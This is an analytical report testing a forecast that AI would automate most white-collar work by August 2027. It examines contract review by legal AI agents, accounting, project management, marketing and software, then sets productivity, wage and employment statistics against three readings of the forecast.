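A single contract shows why lawyers are still involved. A software company might send a customer a master services agreement, which sets the general terms for all later orders, and the customer's lawyers might return it with changes, including one that would make the software company pay unlimited compensation for willful misconduct. Blockchain News describes a similar Harvey task, in which the agent receives earlier versions of the contract, internal memos and a playbook of negotiating positions. It has to accept, negotiate or escalate each change, then produce a revised draft and a list of open issues.

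The table follows the contract through a law firm. The division of work is illustrative, since firms differ.

| Step | AI's part | The person's part | Why a person is needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the file to AI | None | Checks that the client allows it | Client's rules, confidentiality |
| Compare the versions | Finds and lists the changes | Little or none | |
| Sort the changes | Applies the playbook and flags exceptions | Looks for missed issues | Ability |
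| Decide on unlimited compensation | Sets out the options | Asks the client how much risk it will take | Access to information, authority |
| Write the reply | Drafts new wording and the issues list | Edits and approves it | Ability, liability |
| Negotiate | Prepares arguments | Talks to the other side | Access to information |
| Check the final text | Looks for errors and inconsistencies | Reads what AI flagged, and often the rest | Liability |
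| Advise the client to sign | None | Takes responsibility for the advice | Professional rules, liability |

Ability matters most in the sorting and drafting. Grupen and colleagues recorded what agents did during Harvey's test and found that most read the file, ran some analysis and wrote a draft, but only a minority went back to check it. Agents that checked and then revised their draft scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, a large gain when the best model has a pass rate of 7.1%. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that part of the problem is work habits, which developers can probably fix. The final check should also suit AI, since *ContractScrub*, a benchmark for this step, describes it as routine, painstaking work on long documents.

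Missing information is harder to fix with a better model. According to micro1, which built the contract negotiation test with the legal company Crosby, a redline is a move in a negotiation, and the right move depends on timing and on how the two sides stand. The judgment behind it is often not in the document. A lawyer who has heard on the phone that the client's sales director needs the deal to close by Friday will let a minor clause go. An AI agent could do the same if someone told it about the deadline, but then the task would still involve a person.

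The remaining reasons concern who is responsible for mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the Avianca case, in which a court punished lawyers for citing cases that didn't exist, and notes that a database of similar incidents now has more than 2,293 entries. New York's court system adopted a rule on AI in March 2026, which took effect in June. Zhang and colleagues describe clients' instructions restricting outside law firms' use of AI, sometimes for particular matters. They suspect that clients are strictest when the most money is at stake, but treat this as a hypothesis to test.

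People would still be needed in the process even if the AI were free. Gemini 4 Argon cost $10.55 per task in Vals AI's test and took 29 minutes. Lawyers' standard rates are above $1,000 an hour at the most expensive firms and around $600 elsewhere, so an hour of checking at the lower rate costs 57 times as much as the AI's work. This client would save almost nothing with a cheaper model but could save a lot with a more reliable one, because the lawyer could spend less time on sorting, drafting and checking. Someone would still have to ask the client about the compensation clause and answer for the advice.

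### Accountants

The evidence for accountants is more limited. In the MIT FutureTech study, a little more than half of AI answers in their field were usable without edits, but that field includes many other occupations. The month-end close, in which a company checks and finalizes its books, also consists of steps that depend on each other, so a success rate for separate tasks doesn't show whether AI can complete the whole process. For example, AI may match 2,000 bank transactions to invoices without trouble and still need someone to phone a supplier about a missing invoice.

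Surveys suggest that almost every accountant uses AI, but the highest figures come from companies that sell it. CPA Trendlines' *Accountants Race to Tame AI before AI Outruns the Practice* (2026) collects several of these surveys. Karbon, which makes software for accounting firms, reported that 98% of accounting professionals use AI, with 74% using it at least daily. Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software, found that 88% had used it for at least one client service.

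Gallup's random sample produced very different results, with daily use below 30% in both finance and professional services. Karbon's respondents were probably not typical accountants. According to CFOtech, 61% of respondents in a Karbon report used Karbon's own AI product, which suggests that many were its customers.

The same report is more useful on what accountants do with AI. The most common use was communication, at 77%, followed by meeting transcripts, at 59%, and both had grown by at least 14 percentage points in a year. These tasks are part of the job, but they are not what clients hire accountants for, and even this enthusiastic group used AI more for them than for accounting itself. That fits Bick and colleagues' finding that few workers use AI to check documents for accuracy.

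The main professional body expects much more. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Industry Forecasts Bright Future With AI Adoption* (2026) reports on a survey by the Association of International Certified Professional Accountants of more than 6,000 accountants in 25 countries. The respondents were optimistic about AI taking over the number-crunching, and an association executive warned that accountants who don't adopt AI risk becoming irrelevant. These are long-term expectations and don't show how much number-crunching AI had taken over by June.

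There is little employment data on accounting. Accounting Today's *Employers added 50K jobs in December, minus 1.7K in accounting* reported a small job loss in accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services at the end of 2025. ABA Journal reported a gain in accounting the following month. Both changes came before the forecast and are too small to mean much. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported that employment rose in October 2026 in professional and business services, which includes accounting firms. But the sector also includes law firms, temp agencies and office cleaners, so it could grow even if accounting shrank.

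### Project managers

Most figures on project managers come from their professional bodies, which have an interest in the profession's importance, though they don't sell AI models. The Association for Project Management's *AI use in project management nearly doubles in just two years* reports that 70% of 1,000 British project professionals said their organization used AI, up from 36% in 2023. The question was about the organization, so project managers who had never used AI themselves could have answered yes.

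In a newer APM survey, reported in Association Executives' *APM Research Reveals AI Fully Embedded in UK Project Delivery* (2026), 27% of project professionals said AI was "fully embedded" in their workflows. That is well below what the headline implies, and embedding AI in a workflow is quite different from fully automating it. The uses included summarizing documents, forecasting risks and allocating staff. If AI forecasts that a building will be finished two months late, someone still has to choose between paying for overtime and telling the client. In Tempo's *The 2026 State of AI in Portfolio Management Report* (2026), a vendor survey of more than 300 project leaders, 91% were using or piloting AI, but a pilot may cover very little work.

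None of these surveys measured how well AI did the tasks or how many it did alone, so they don't settle reading A or reading B. The nature of the job is a reason to doubt both. A project manager can easily hand a status report to AI, but the facts in it often come from asking a dozen people what they have finished and judging who is being too optimistic.

AI may even add to this work. The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026), a reprint of O'Connor's column, has a caption suggesting that a surge in AI output could require more co-ordination and decisions. If a team produces three designs in the time it used to spend on one, somebody has to arrange three reviews. In the Project Management Institute's *Why Complex Projects Fail* (2026), 81% of project professionals said projects had become more complex in recent years. The institute trains and certifies people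 to manage complex projects, so it has an interest in that finding, and the figure doesn't show that AI is the cause.

The biggest gap is in the evidence on jobs. The monthly payroll figures are broken down by industry, and project managers work in nearly every industry, from construction to hospitals. The Current Population Survey records occupation, but its monthly counts for any single occupation are noisy. The annual averages for 2026 will be more reliable and normally come out early the following year, around the time the forecast first falls due.

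### Marketing staff

Marketing people write a lot of short texts from a clear brief, the kind of task AI does best in tests. Sales and marketing is also one of the most common uses of AI among firms that use it, according to the Census supplement. Reading A is therefore probably true of advertising copy and product descriptions. It is much less certain for the rest of the job, because a reader can judge whether an advertisement is well written but not whether it will sell anything.

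Much of a senior marketer's remaining work is meetings. In The Star's *That meeting you hate may keep AI from stealing your job* (2026), Noam Scheiber describes a chief marketing officer named Sirk who works for two companies at once. AI has greatly sped up his work, but he still has regular meetings with each company's chief executive, top executives and others. A third company would add 50% to his meetings, and with a fourth, meetings would fill almost his entire week.

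Those figures imply that meetings for each company take up about a quarter of his week, so meetings for his two current companies take up half. Even if AI did all his other work, it would be doing only half of his job by hours. But he would then have time to work for four companies instead of two, and the extra two would not need to hire another marketing chief. AI could therefore reduce the number of marketing chiefs employed even though his own meetings protect him. He is only one executive, and a junior copywriter who spends most of the day writing has far less protection.

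Data on marketing jobs have the same weakness as data on project managers. The payroll survey covers advertising agencies, but many marketers work for the companies whose products they promote. Goldman Sachs counts marketing among the fields where AI is already holding down employment, so marketing may be the first of Suleyman's four professions to lose jobs to AI. It is still unknown how many marketing tasks AI does without a person.

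### Software engineers

Suleyman's forecast should be most likely to hold in software. METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on well-specified coding tasks, and Gallup found more daily AI users in technology than in any other sector. Code is also easier to check than a contract, where a mistake may stay hidden until a dispute years later.

Even with these advantages, people remain involved. In October, OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of its researchers' two-to-four-hour assignments without help. Chen and Stratton found that code review became the bottleneck when firms adopted agents.

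This weakens his argument from software to the other professions. If AI hasn't removed people from most tasks in the field where its work is easiest to check, it is unlikely to do so in law or accounting within the next eight months. Suleyman could reply that software changed very quickly once agents became good enough, and that other professions are a year or two behind. He may well be right, but a year or two from now is mostly after his August 2027 deadline.

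AI's effect on jobs is harder to judge. Employment among young developers has fallen behind that of older ones, which may be an early result of AI. Software engineers and project managers work in many industries, so payroll figures for technology companies leave out those employed by banks and retailers.

The table sets the evidence for each profession against the three readings.

| Profession | A: AI can do most tasks at human level | B: AI does most tasks and no person takes part | C: The jobs disappear |
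| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers | Plausible for single documents; not shown for whole assignments | No; lawyers at large firms billed more hours in 2025 | No; US legal services had 1.8% more jobs in July 2026 than a year before |
| Accountants | Uncertain; usable answers to separate tasks don't show that AI can close the books | Very unlikely; the top uses are communication and meeting transcripts | No sign of it, but the figures are old or too broad |
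| Project managers | Unknown; surveys measure use, not ability | Very unlikely; 27% call AI "fully embedded", with people still in charge | Unknown; payroll figures don't separate them |
| Marketing staff | Probably true for short texts; unknown for the rest | Unknown; heavy use, but no count of unaided tasks | Some pressure on jobs, according to Goldman Sachs; size unclear |
| Software engineers | True for well-specified tasks that a program can check | Not shown; people still review code and step in | Young developers have lost ground; unclear for the whole profession |

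## Productivity and pay

A change as large as the one Suleyman predicted would show up in national statistics, even without surveys of law firms. Economists would look first for a jump in labor productivity, or output per hour worked, and they can calculate its expected size with simple arithmetic.

### The jump the forecast implies

Suppose white-collar work takes up 40% of all hours worked, AI fully automates half of it, and the economy produces exactly as much as before. It then needs 20% fewer hours, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Dividing the same output by 80% of the hours gives a 25% rise in output per hour:

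change in output per hour = 1 ÷ (1 − w × a) − 1

Here w is white-collar work's share of all hours, and a is the share of that work that AI has automated.

| Office hours automated | Fall in total hours | Rise in output per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 4% | 4% |
| 25% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 75% | 30% | 43% |

The 40% is a round number. At 30% the rise would be 18%, and at 50% it would be 33%. The calculation also takes "most tasks" to mean half the hours. If AI took over most of a lawyer's tasks, but only short ones that added up to 30% of office hours, output per hour would rise by 14%.

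The gain also depends on what people do with the freed time. The example assumes they stop working those hours. If they instead fill them with extra work worth as much per hour as the old work, output rises by 20%. If they waste half the freed time at their desks, the gain shrinks to 11%, because the official figures count those hours as worked. The gain disappears only if they waste all of it, and few employers would keep paying for that.

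The last assumption is that statisticians measure prices correctly. Suppose a law firm used to charge $1,000 for a contract review and now charges $200 because AI does the work. If the price index doesn't reflect the cut, the firm's measured output falls by 80% even though its actual output hasn't fallen. Large-scale automation could then raise measured productivity much less than it should, though the fall in hours would still be visible.

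A 25% rise over 18 months is about 16% a year. At the US economy's long-run average of 2.1% a year, the same rise would take almost 11 years.

### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked, including those of the self-employed. Its headline figure covers nonfarm businesses, which produced about 76% of GDP in 2025. The figure excludes government agencies and nonprofits, so it would not reflect automation in a tax office.

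Output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That equals the average since 1947. Headlines in November, such as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), reported the annualized rate, which is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace lasted a year. The increase within the quarter was about 0.9%.

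Suleyman gave his interview in the middle of the first quarter, and productivity grew by about 1.4% in total over the next two quarters. Steady growth toward a 25% gain by the third quarter of 2027 would have produced almost 8% over the same period. Automation might come late and suddenly, but productivity would then have to rise by about 23% in the following four quarters to reach 25%.

The separate figures for output and hours are just as far from the forecast. The August release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output grew by 2.5% in the year to the second quarter while hours grew by 0.2%. In the example, either hours fall by 20% or output rises by about as much, and neither has begun to happen. The hours figure also makes it hard to argue that automation has taken place but is missing from the data because of the price indexes.

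The formula can also estimate how many hours AI has removed from the growth in productivity. If AI accounted for all of the past year's 2.1% growth, and better machinery and management for none of it, AI would have removed about 2% of all hours, or 5% of office hours. The true share could be higher if some of the saved time was wasted, but 5% is a rough ceiling and is far below half.

### Whether AI explains any of the growth

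Whatever caused the growth, this comparison is strong evidence against reading B, that AI does most office tasks with no person involved. Economists are debating a much smaller effect than reading B would produce.

Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University is the best-known optimist. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported his view for Fortune four days after Suleyman's interview appeared. Brynjolfsson thought that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In the J-curve theory, which he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, firms that adopt a powerful new technology first spend time training people and redesigning work. Those hours count as input but produce nothing the firm can sell yet, so measured productivity dips before it climbs.

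If ten people in a 100-person firm spend a year preparing its data and procedures for AI, output per hour falls by 10%. If they return to their normal work the next year and everyone is 5% faster than at the start, measured growth that year is almost 17% (1.05 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.17), but the lasting gain is only 5%. Measured growth therefore makes the investment phase look worse than it is and can make the harvest phase look better than it is.

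Whether productivity growth has doubled depends on the starting point. In the Bureau's August tables, productivity in the business sector, which includes farms, grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025, so "doubling" only makes sense against an earlier, weaker period. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares growth of 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 with 2.4% since 2022. The think tank doubts that technology caused the increase, because the pattern across sectors doesn't clearly point to it.

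Ma quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, a research firm, who made a more specific case for AI. Brown argued that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 even though employment in the sector fell. Companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, he wrote, but they kept cutting staff after business began to boom. He concluded that AI was "making a large contribution to productivity growth". This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from the sector that sells AI. If customers buy twice as much computing from a cloud company, its output per worker rises sharply whether or not AI has taken over any of its employees' tasks.

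Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in November that he believed AI was starting to raise productivity a little (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman 2026). He said the signs were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve staff economists reached much the same view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI had so far had little effect on national productivity, and thought that the recent pickup came mostly from causes that predate generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. They expect large and lasting effects eventually. Economists at the Kansas City Fed found that productivity grew faster in industries with higher AI adoption, but that a small set of industries accounted for most of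 the national gain and adoption explained little of the overall shift.

None of these economists sells AI, unlike the companies whose forecasts they are checking. They also disagree less than the headlines suggest. Almost everything they wrote is consistent with a small positive effect, except Brown's use of "large".

The St. Louis Fed estimated that by late 2024, generative AI had made productivity 1.1% higher than in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). Total productivity grew 1.6% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2024, or about 3.9% over the two years, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the growth. Fortune called AI's contribution modest compared with total growth, but that share seems substantial for a technology that was two years old.

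In May 2026, American workers reported time savings from AI equal to 2.2% of work hours. If they had turned all the saved time into extra output, productivity would be about 2.2% higher than without AI, an average gain of roughly 0.6% a year over three and a half years. This estimate is probably too high. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some data rest on the assumption that people use all saved time productively.

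### Why the cause is hard to identify

An effect of half a percent a year is hard to distinguish from other influences on productivity, such as ordinary changes in demand. If a firm gets 3% more orders and its existing staff work faster to fill them, its output per hour rises by 3% without any new technology. *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026), a blog post, reports a San Francisco Fed finding that the US economy grew by around 2.5% a year for three years while employment growth slowed to near zero. Automation would produce that pattern, but so would employers who are cautious about hiring and get more work from their existing staff. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises the further possibility that weak hiring was holding productivity back.

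The construction of data centers also adds to output, and it would do so even if nobody ever used them for office work. Furman estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's own model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and the computers inside them was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which don't count towards GDP, and that leaves

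1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

of GDP. Share prices rose along with the investment and encouraged their owners to spend more, which takes the total to about 0.6%. Even this isn't all productivity growth, because the boom also lowered unemployment by an estimated 0.3 percentage points, so people worked more hours to produce the extra output.

An end to the boom could distort the figures in the other direction before August 2027. In Furman's model, economic growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year if investment in data centers ends and the related gains in share prices disappear. Measured productivity might weaken as a result, but that would not mean office AI had stopped working.

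Revisions are a more mundane problem. The Bureau publishes its first estimates before it has all the data, then corrects them:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | Not yet revised |

All of these figures are annualized. The second-quarter correction appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026), which lists 2.1% as the previous figure. A typical revision is as large as the entire AI effect economists are looking for. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reduced its count of hours worked for every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised measured productivity.

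Firms reorganize slowly around a new technology, which makes it hard to judge when productivity gains will arrive. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little while their machines still ran off the old drive belts. The large gains came after they rebuilt the factory to give each machine its own motor. In an essay for EIG (2026), Syverson calls AI plausibly the newest technology of this kind, and earlier ones did speed up productivity growth. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) found no strong evidence of a new era in two standard measures, but it did find a resemblance to the mixed signals of the early 1990s, some years before the computer boom appeared in the data.

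That parallel is encouraging for AI, but a delay of several years would run past Suleyman's deadline. The J-curve is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can interpret slow growth as a sign of investment and fast growth as the return on that investment. To test it, researchers would have to measure how much time firms spend on reorganizing, which the national figures don't include.

All these problems matter for effects of a percentage point or two. They make it impossible to tell whether AI added 0.2% or 0.8% to last year's productivity, but a rise of 25% would still show up in the data.

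### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives whether they thought AI had changed their own firms, which no national statistic records. In this survey, the largest of its kind in 2026, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although most of them used it.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. These numbers are consistent, since a firm that produces 0.8% more with 0.7% fewer people raises its output per person by about 1.5%. The expected changes are tiny compared with the forecast, since the example above requires a productivity gain about 18 times as large in half the time.

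Executives could be wrong, since they may not know how much their staff use AI. An accountant who finishes a report in half the time has no strong reason to tell the boss, which could partly explain why workers report savings that most firms haven't noticed. Executives are also likely to base their forecasts on this year's software and miss a sudden improvement. But they decide whether to hand work over to AI and whether to replace people who leave. If they planned to automate half of their office work by August 2027, they would almost certainly expect to lose more than 0.7% of their jobs.

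### Pay

AI might change what people earn before it changes how many have jobs, and pay could rise or fall. If AI does a lawyer's routine research and leaves the difficult judgments, the lawyer's remaining hours become more valuable and pay could rise. If it writes the answers for a customer service representative who only has to paste them in, the employer can hire someone with less experience and pay less. Falling pay in an occupation may therefore be evidence of an AI effect, but it doesn't show that AI has fully automated anything.

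Pay has lagged behind productivity across the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that productivity rose by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while inflation-adjusted hourly compensation fell by 0.1%. Workers received 52.9% of output as pay and benefits, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

Hourly compensation rose by 3.7% before adjusting for inflation, but prices rose slightly more, so real compensation fell slightly. The labor share had also been declining for years before ChatGPT existed. These declines are therefore weak evidence that employers are keeping the gains from AI.

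AI may have contributed to the inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, describes how demand from AI companies has raised the cost of electronic components, and manufacturers are passing the increase on to buyers of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues think the price effects have been large enough to raise headline inflation. The AI boom can therefore lower the real pay of workers such as nurses and plumbers even if it automates none of their tasks.

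Isolating AI's effect on particular occupations requires comparing them. Edlich and Slok (2026) did this for Apollo in July in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which covers 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured exposure to AI with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for, and counted occupations scoring at least 0.5 as highly exposed. They then used difference-in-differences, with 2023 as the dividing line.

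The model uses two kinds of adjustment, called fixed effects. An adjustment for each occupation removes permanent differences, such as lawyers earning more than clerks, and an adjustment for each year removes anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a general rise in prices. The remaining differences show how far the exposed occupations moved away from the others.

Edlich and Slok found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations but no detectable effect on employment. They attribute this to firms profiting from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting jobs.

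| Group | Estimated decline in real wage growth |
| --- | --- |
| All highly exposed occupations | 6.7% |
| Lowest-paid quarter | 10.7% |
| Service workers | 24.3% |
| Top earners | No significant effect |

A 6.7% "decline in wage growth" could mean that raises are 6.7% smaller or that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been. For someone who earns $50,000 and would otherwise get a real raise of 2%, the first meaning implies a raise of 1.87%, a difference of $67 in the first year. The second implies a loss of $3,350. The study's estimate of the total loss suggests the second meaning, since $28 billion a year among 5.8 million workers is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a $72,000 salary. But workers in the lowest-paid quarter, where the estimated effect is much larger than average, earn far less than $72,000.

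The pattern is almost the reverse of what Suleyman's forecast would suggest. Lawyers, accountants and marketing managers are mostly well paid, and the study finds no significant effect on top earners. The largest estimate is for service workers, many of whose tasks are physical. AI could have weakened the position of people who are easy to replace, or something else may have affected low-paid workers after 2023. Their wages had grown unusually fast during the staff shortages that followed the pandemic, and a return to normal would look like a decline. The year adjustment would remove this effect only if it was the same in exposed and unexposed occupations.

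The exposure scores also depend on matching Claude conversations to occupations, which is difficult. Edlich and Slok acknowledge this and show that exposure measures disagree more as average exposure rises, but they still treat their wage estimate as conservative.

Apollo is an asset manager, and the value of its investments may depend on how people see AI. But it doesn't develop AI, and Slok had no obvious attachment to this conclusion. In April he wrote that AI was invisible in the macroeconomic data, and at the end of May he published a note called "Zero Evidence of AI-Related Job Losses" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*). The July study contradicts his April statement, at least for wages, but not his May claim about job losses.

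Lichtenberg also describes a Software Finder survey of 1,005 workers in which those who embraced AI earned $81,526 on average, compared with $65,645 for those who resisted it. Managers and other high earners are more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so the survey doesn't refute Apollo's finding or show that using AI raises pay.

In September, labor economist Guy Berger devoted a section of his newsletter, *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, to AI exposure, wage growth and the proper use of the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics. This Bureau of Labor Statistics survey is the usual source for pay in hundreds of occupations, but the Bureau designed it to measure pay levels, not year-to-year changes. Each annual estimate combines responses from three years, so the 2025 figures still include answers from before 2024. The Bureau updates the older answers using wage trends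 for broad groups of occupations. A sudden change in one occupation's pay would therefore appear late and smoothed out.

The blurring is a reason for caution about any study of yearly changes in such data, but it doesn't refute Apollo's and could even make a real effect look smaller. Still, Apollo's result needs confirmation from individual pay records because it is strongest among service workers, absent among top earners and sensitive to how researchers measure exposure. Stanford researchers who used payroll records for young workers found nearly the opposite, with an effect on employment but little on base pay.

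## Employment, unemployment and layoffs across the workforce

Headlines in February recast Suleyman's forecast as reading C, that the jobs disappear. About 160 million people work in the United States. If 40% of them do office work, as in the productivity example, there are 64 million office jobs. To eliminate half of those within 18 months, employers would have to cut almost 1.8 million a month. At that rate, they would have cut about 16 million by November.

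A loss that large would show up in any employment survey. The serious disagreement among economists is about losses of a few hundred thousand jobs, which are much harder to detect.

### The November jobs report

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its November figures on 4 December. According to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), payroll employment fell by 6,000 and unemployment was 4.0%. The payroll figure comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey.

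The fall of 6,000 jobs means little by itself, since the margin of error for a monthly change in payrolls is more than 100,000, but it fits a pattern of weak hiring. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that analysts had expected a gain of around 90,000 and that the Bureau had cut its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000.

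The unemployment rate fell by a tenth of a point, but mainly because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by 1 million over the year. The rate could therefore be hiding some displaced office workers who have given up looking. A rough upper limit is easy to calculate. With a labor force of about 170 million, 4.0% unemployment is 6.8 million people. Adding back all of the missing million as unemployed gives

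(6.8 + 1) ÷ (170 + 1) ≈ 4.6%

Many of the people who left must have retired or had other reasons unrelated to AI, so the true figure would be lower. Even 4.6% would be an ordinary rate by historical standards.

Economists disagree about what the report shows. Rainey quotes Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics, who called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one, which leaves employers few people to hire. But pay usually rises faster than prices when employers compete for scarce workers. Hourly wages grew by 3% over the year while inflation was 3.7%, which suggests that employers weren't competing very hard. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation, which would slow hiring with or without AI.

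Office-based industries don't stand out. The Bureau found little or no change in any major industry in November, and these include information, finance, and professional and business services. Rainey's figures allow a slightly closer look. Private employers added 6,000 jobs in total:

| Private industry | Change in November |
| --- | --- |
| Health care | +17,000 |
| Manufacturing | +13,000 |
| Construction | +8,000 |
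| Retail | −6,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −13,000 |
| Leisure and hospitality | −31,000 |
| All other private industries (calculated) | +18,000 |

The last row is a mixed group that contains most office-based industries, along with private schools, wholesalers and repair shops. Its gain is well within the margin of error, but the month's losses were in restaurants, hotels and warehouses, not in offices. In October, the Bureau also reported a gain in professional and business services.

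Longer trends by industry would be more informative than a single month's data, but they are hard to attribute to AI. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) points out that computers and the internet were changing how companies do business, and whom they employ, long before AI. An industry can also replace clerks with engineers while its total employment stays steady, so data by occupation are needed too.

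### Whether the mix of occupations is changing

Since 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale, a research center that doesn't sell AI, has compared the mix of occupations in the Current Population Survey with the mix in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Its researchers reasoned that if AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, a smaller share of workers would be in the occupations most at risk.

To put the change into one number, they used a dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each occupation's share of employment:

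index = ½ × Σ |new share − old share|

An imaginary economy with three occupations shows how it works.

| Occupation | Old share | New share | Absolute change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accountants | 20% | 15% | 5 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 33% | 3 points |
| Drivers | 50% | 52% | 2 points |

The absolute changes add up to 10 points. The index is half of that, or 5, because an accountant who becomes a nurse counts twice, once in the fall in accountants and once in the rise in nurses. An index of 5 means that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix.

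The index would also be 5 if accountants had gained the 5 points instead of losing them. If all three occupations lost a tenth of their jobs, their shares wouldn't change and the index would be zero. Because the index can't fall below zero, random errors in the survey push it up instead of canceling out. An index above zero therefore isn't evidence of disruption by itself, so the researchers had to compare it with a baseline.

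Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, the Yale researchers' account of their first report, compares the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch with the years after computers and the internet arrived. The mix of occupations had changed slightly faster than in the earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT existed. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had remained steady, and exposed occupations had not become more common among the unemployed.

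That report appeared in 2025, before most firms had tried AI agents, so the newer results matter more. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) summarizes an update the Budget Lab published on 14 October 2026. The researchers found no connection between their measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and still no clear sign that shifts in the mix of occupations had followed AI's arrival.

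This is strong evidence against the headlines' version of reading C. In our example, 40 of every 100 workers do office work. If half of those office workers lost their jobs and all found other kinds of work, the office share would fall from 40% to 20% and the index would rise to at least 20. If none of them found work, 20 of the remaining 80 workers would be in offices, or 25%, and the index would be at least 15. Researchers would not describe either shift as stability.

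It is weaker evidence against small effects. The researchers acknowledge that their method might miss these, though it would clearly detect large ones. If an occupation with 0.5% of all workers lost a fifth of its jobs and those people spread out across other occupations, the index would rise by only 0.1.

The newsletter writer Dave Friedman objects that AI has changed work in ways these statistics can't detect, because the official job categories stay the same while the work inside them changes. The survey still counts someone who now spends the day checking AI's reconciliations as an accountant. Friedman is right, but his objection mainly applies to using the index to test reading B, that AI does most of the tasks with no person involved. It matters less for reading C, which is about whether the accountant still has a job, because the survey records that.

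### Unemployment among exposed workers

Another approach is to ask whether people in exposed occupations are having more trouble staying in work than everyone else. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published such an analysis in July 2026, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*.

McCrory identified occupations in which people use Claude to automate a large share of the tasks. He used the Bureau's data to compare unemployment among workers in those occupations with unemployment among less exposed workers. Unemployment in the exposed group had not risen relative to the rest.

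He concluded that AI had not yet significantly affected the US labor market and didn't expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within the next year. That year ends in July 2027, just before the forecast's final deadline. He based this partly on the findings that no job on the O*NET list has all its tasks handled by Claude and that complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its errors.

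His measure of exposure comes from the records of his employer, Anthropic, so this isn't independent evidence. The company could benefit from reassuring the public and lawmakers that AI isn't destroying jobs. But his result contradicts its chief executive, so the company probably wasn't coordinating its message. Dario Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years.

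The better reason to believe McCrory is that people outside the industry get similar results. The Yale researchers found no link between AI use and unemployment. Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, reported in February that the Yale team had also found no change in how long people from highly exposed jobs stay unemployed. Edlich and Slok found no detectable effect on employment, but they did find one on pay. These studies aren't completely independent evidence, since Edlich and Slok also took their exposure scores from Anthropic's data, and the Yale team has used those scores too.

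Comparisons of unemployment by occupation leave out graduates who have never had a job, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. Results for young people are mixed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in graduate unemployment in summer 2026, but the Stanford payroll study described by SIEPR, a research institute at the university, found falling employment among early-career workers in exposed jobs.

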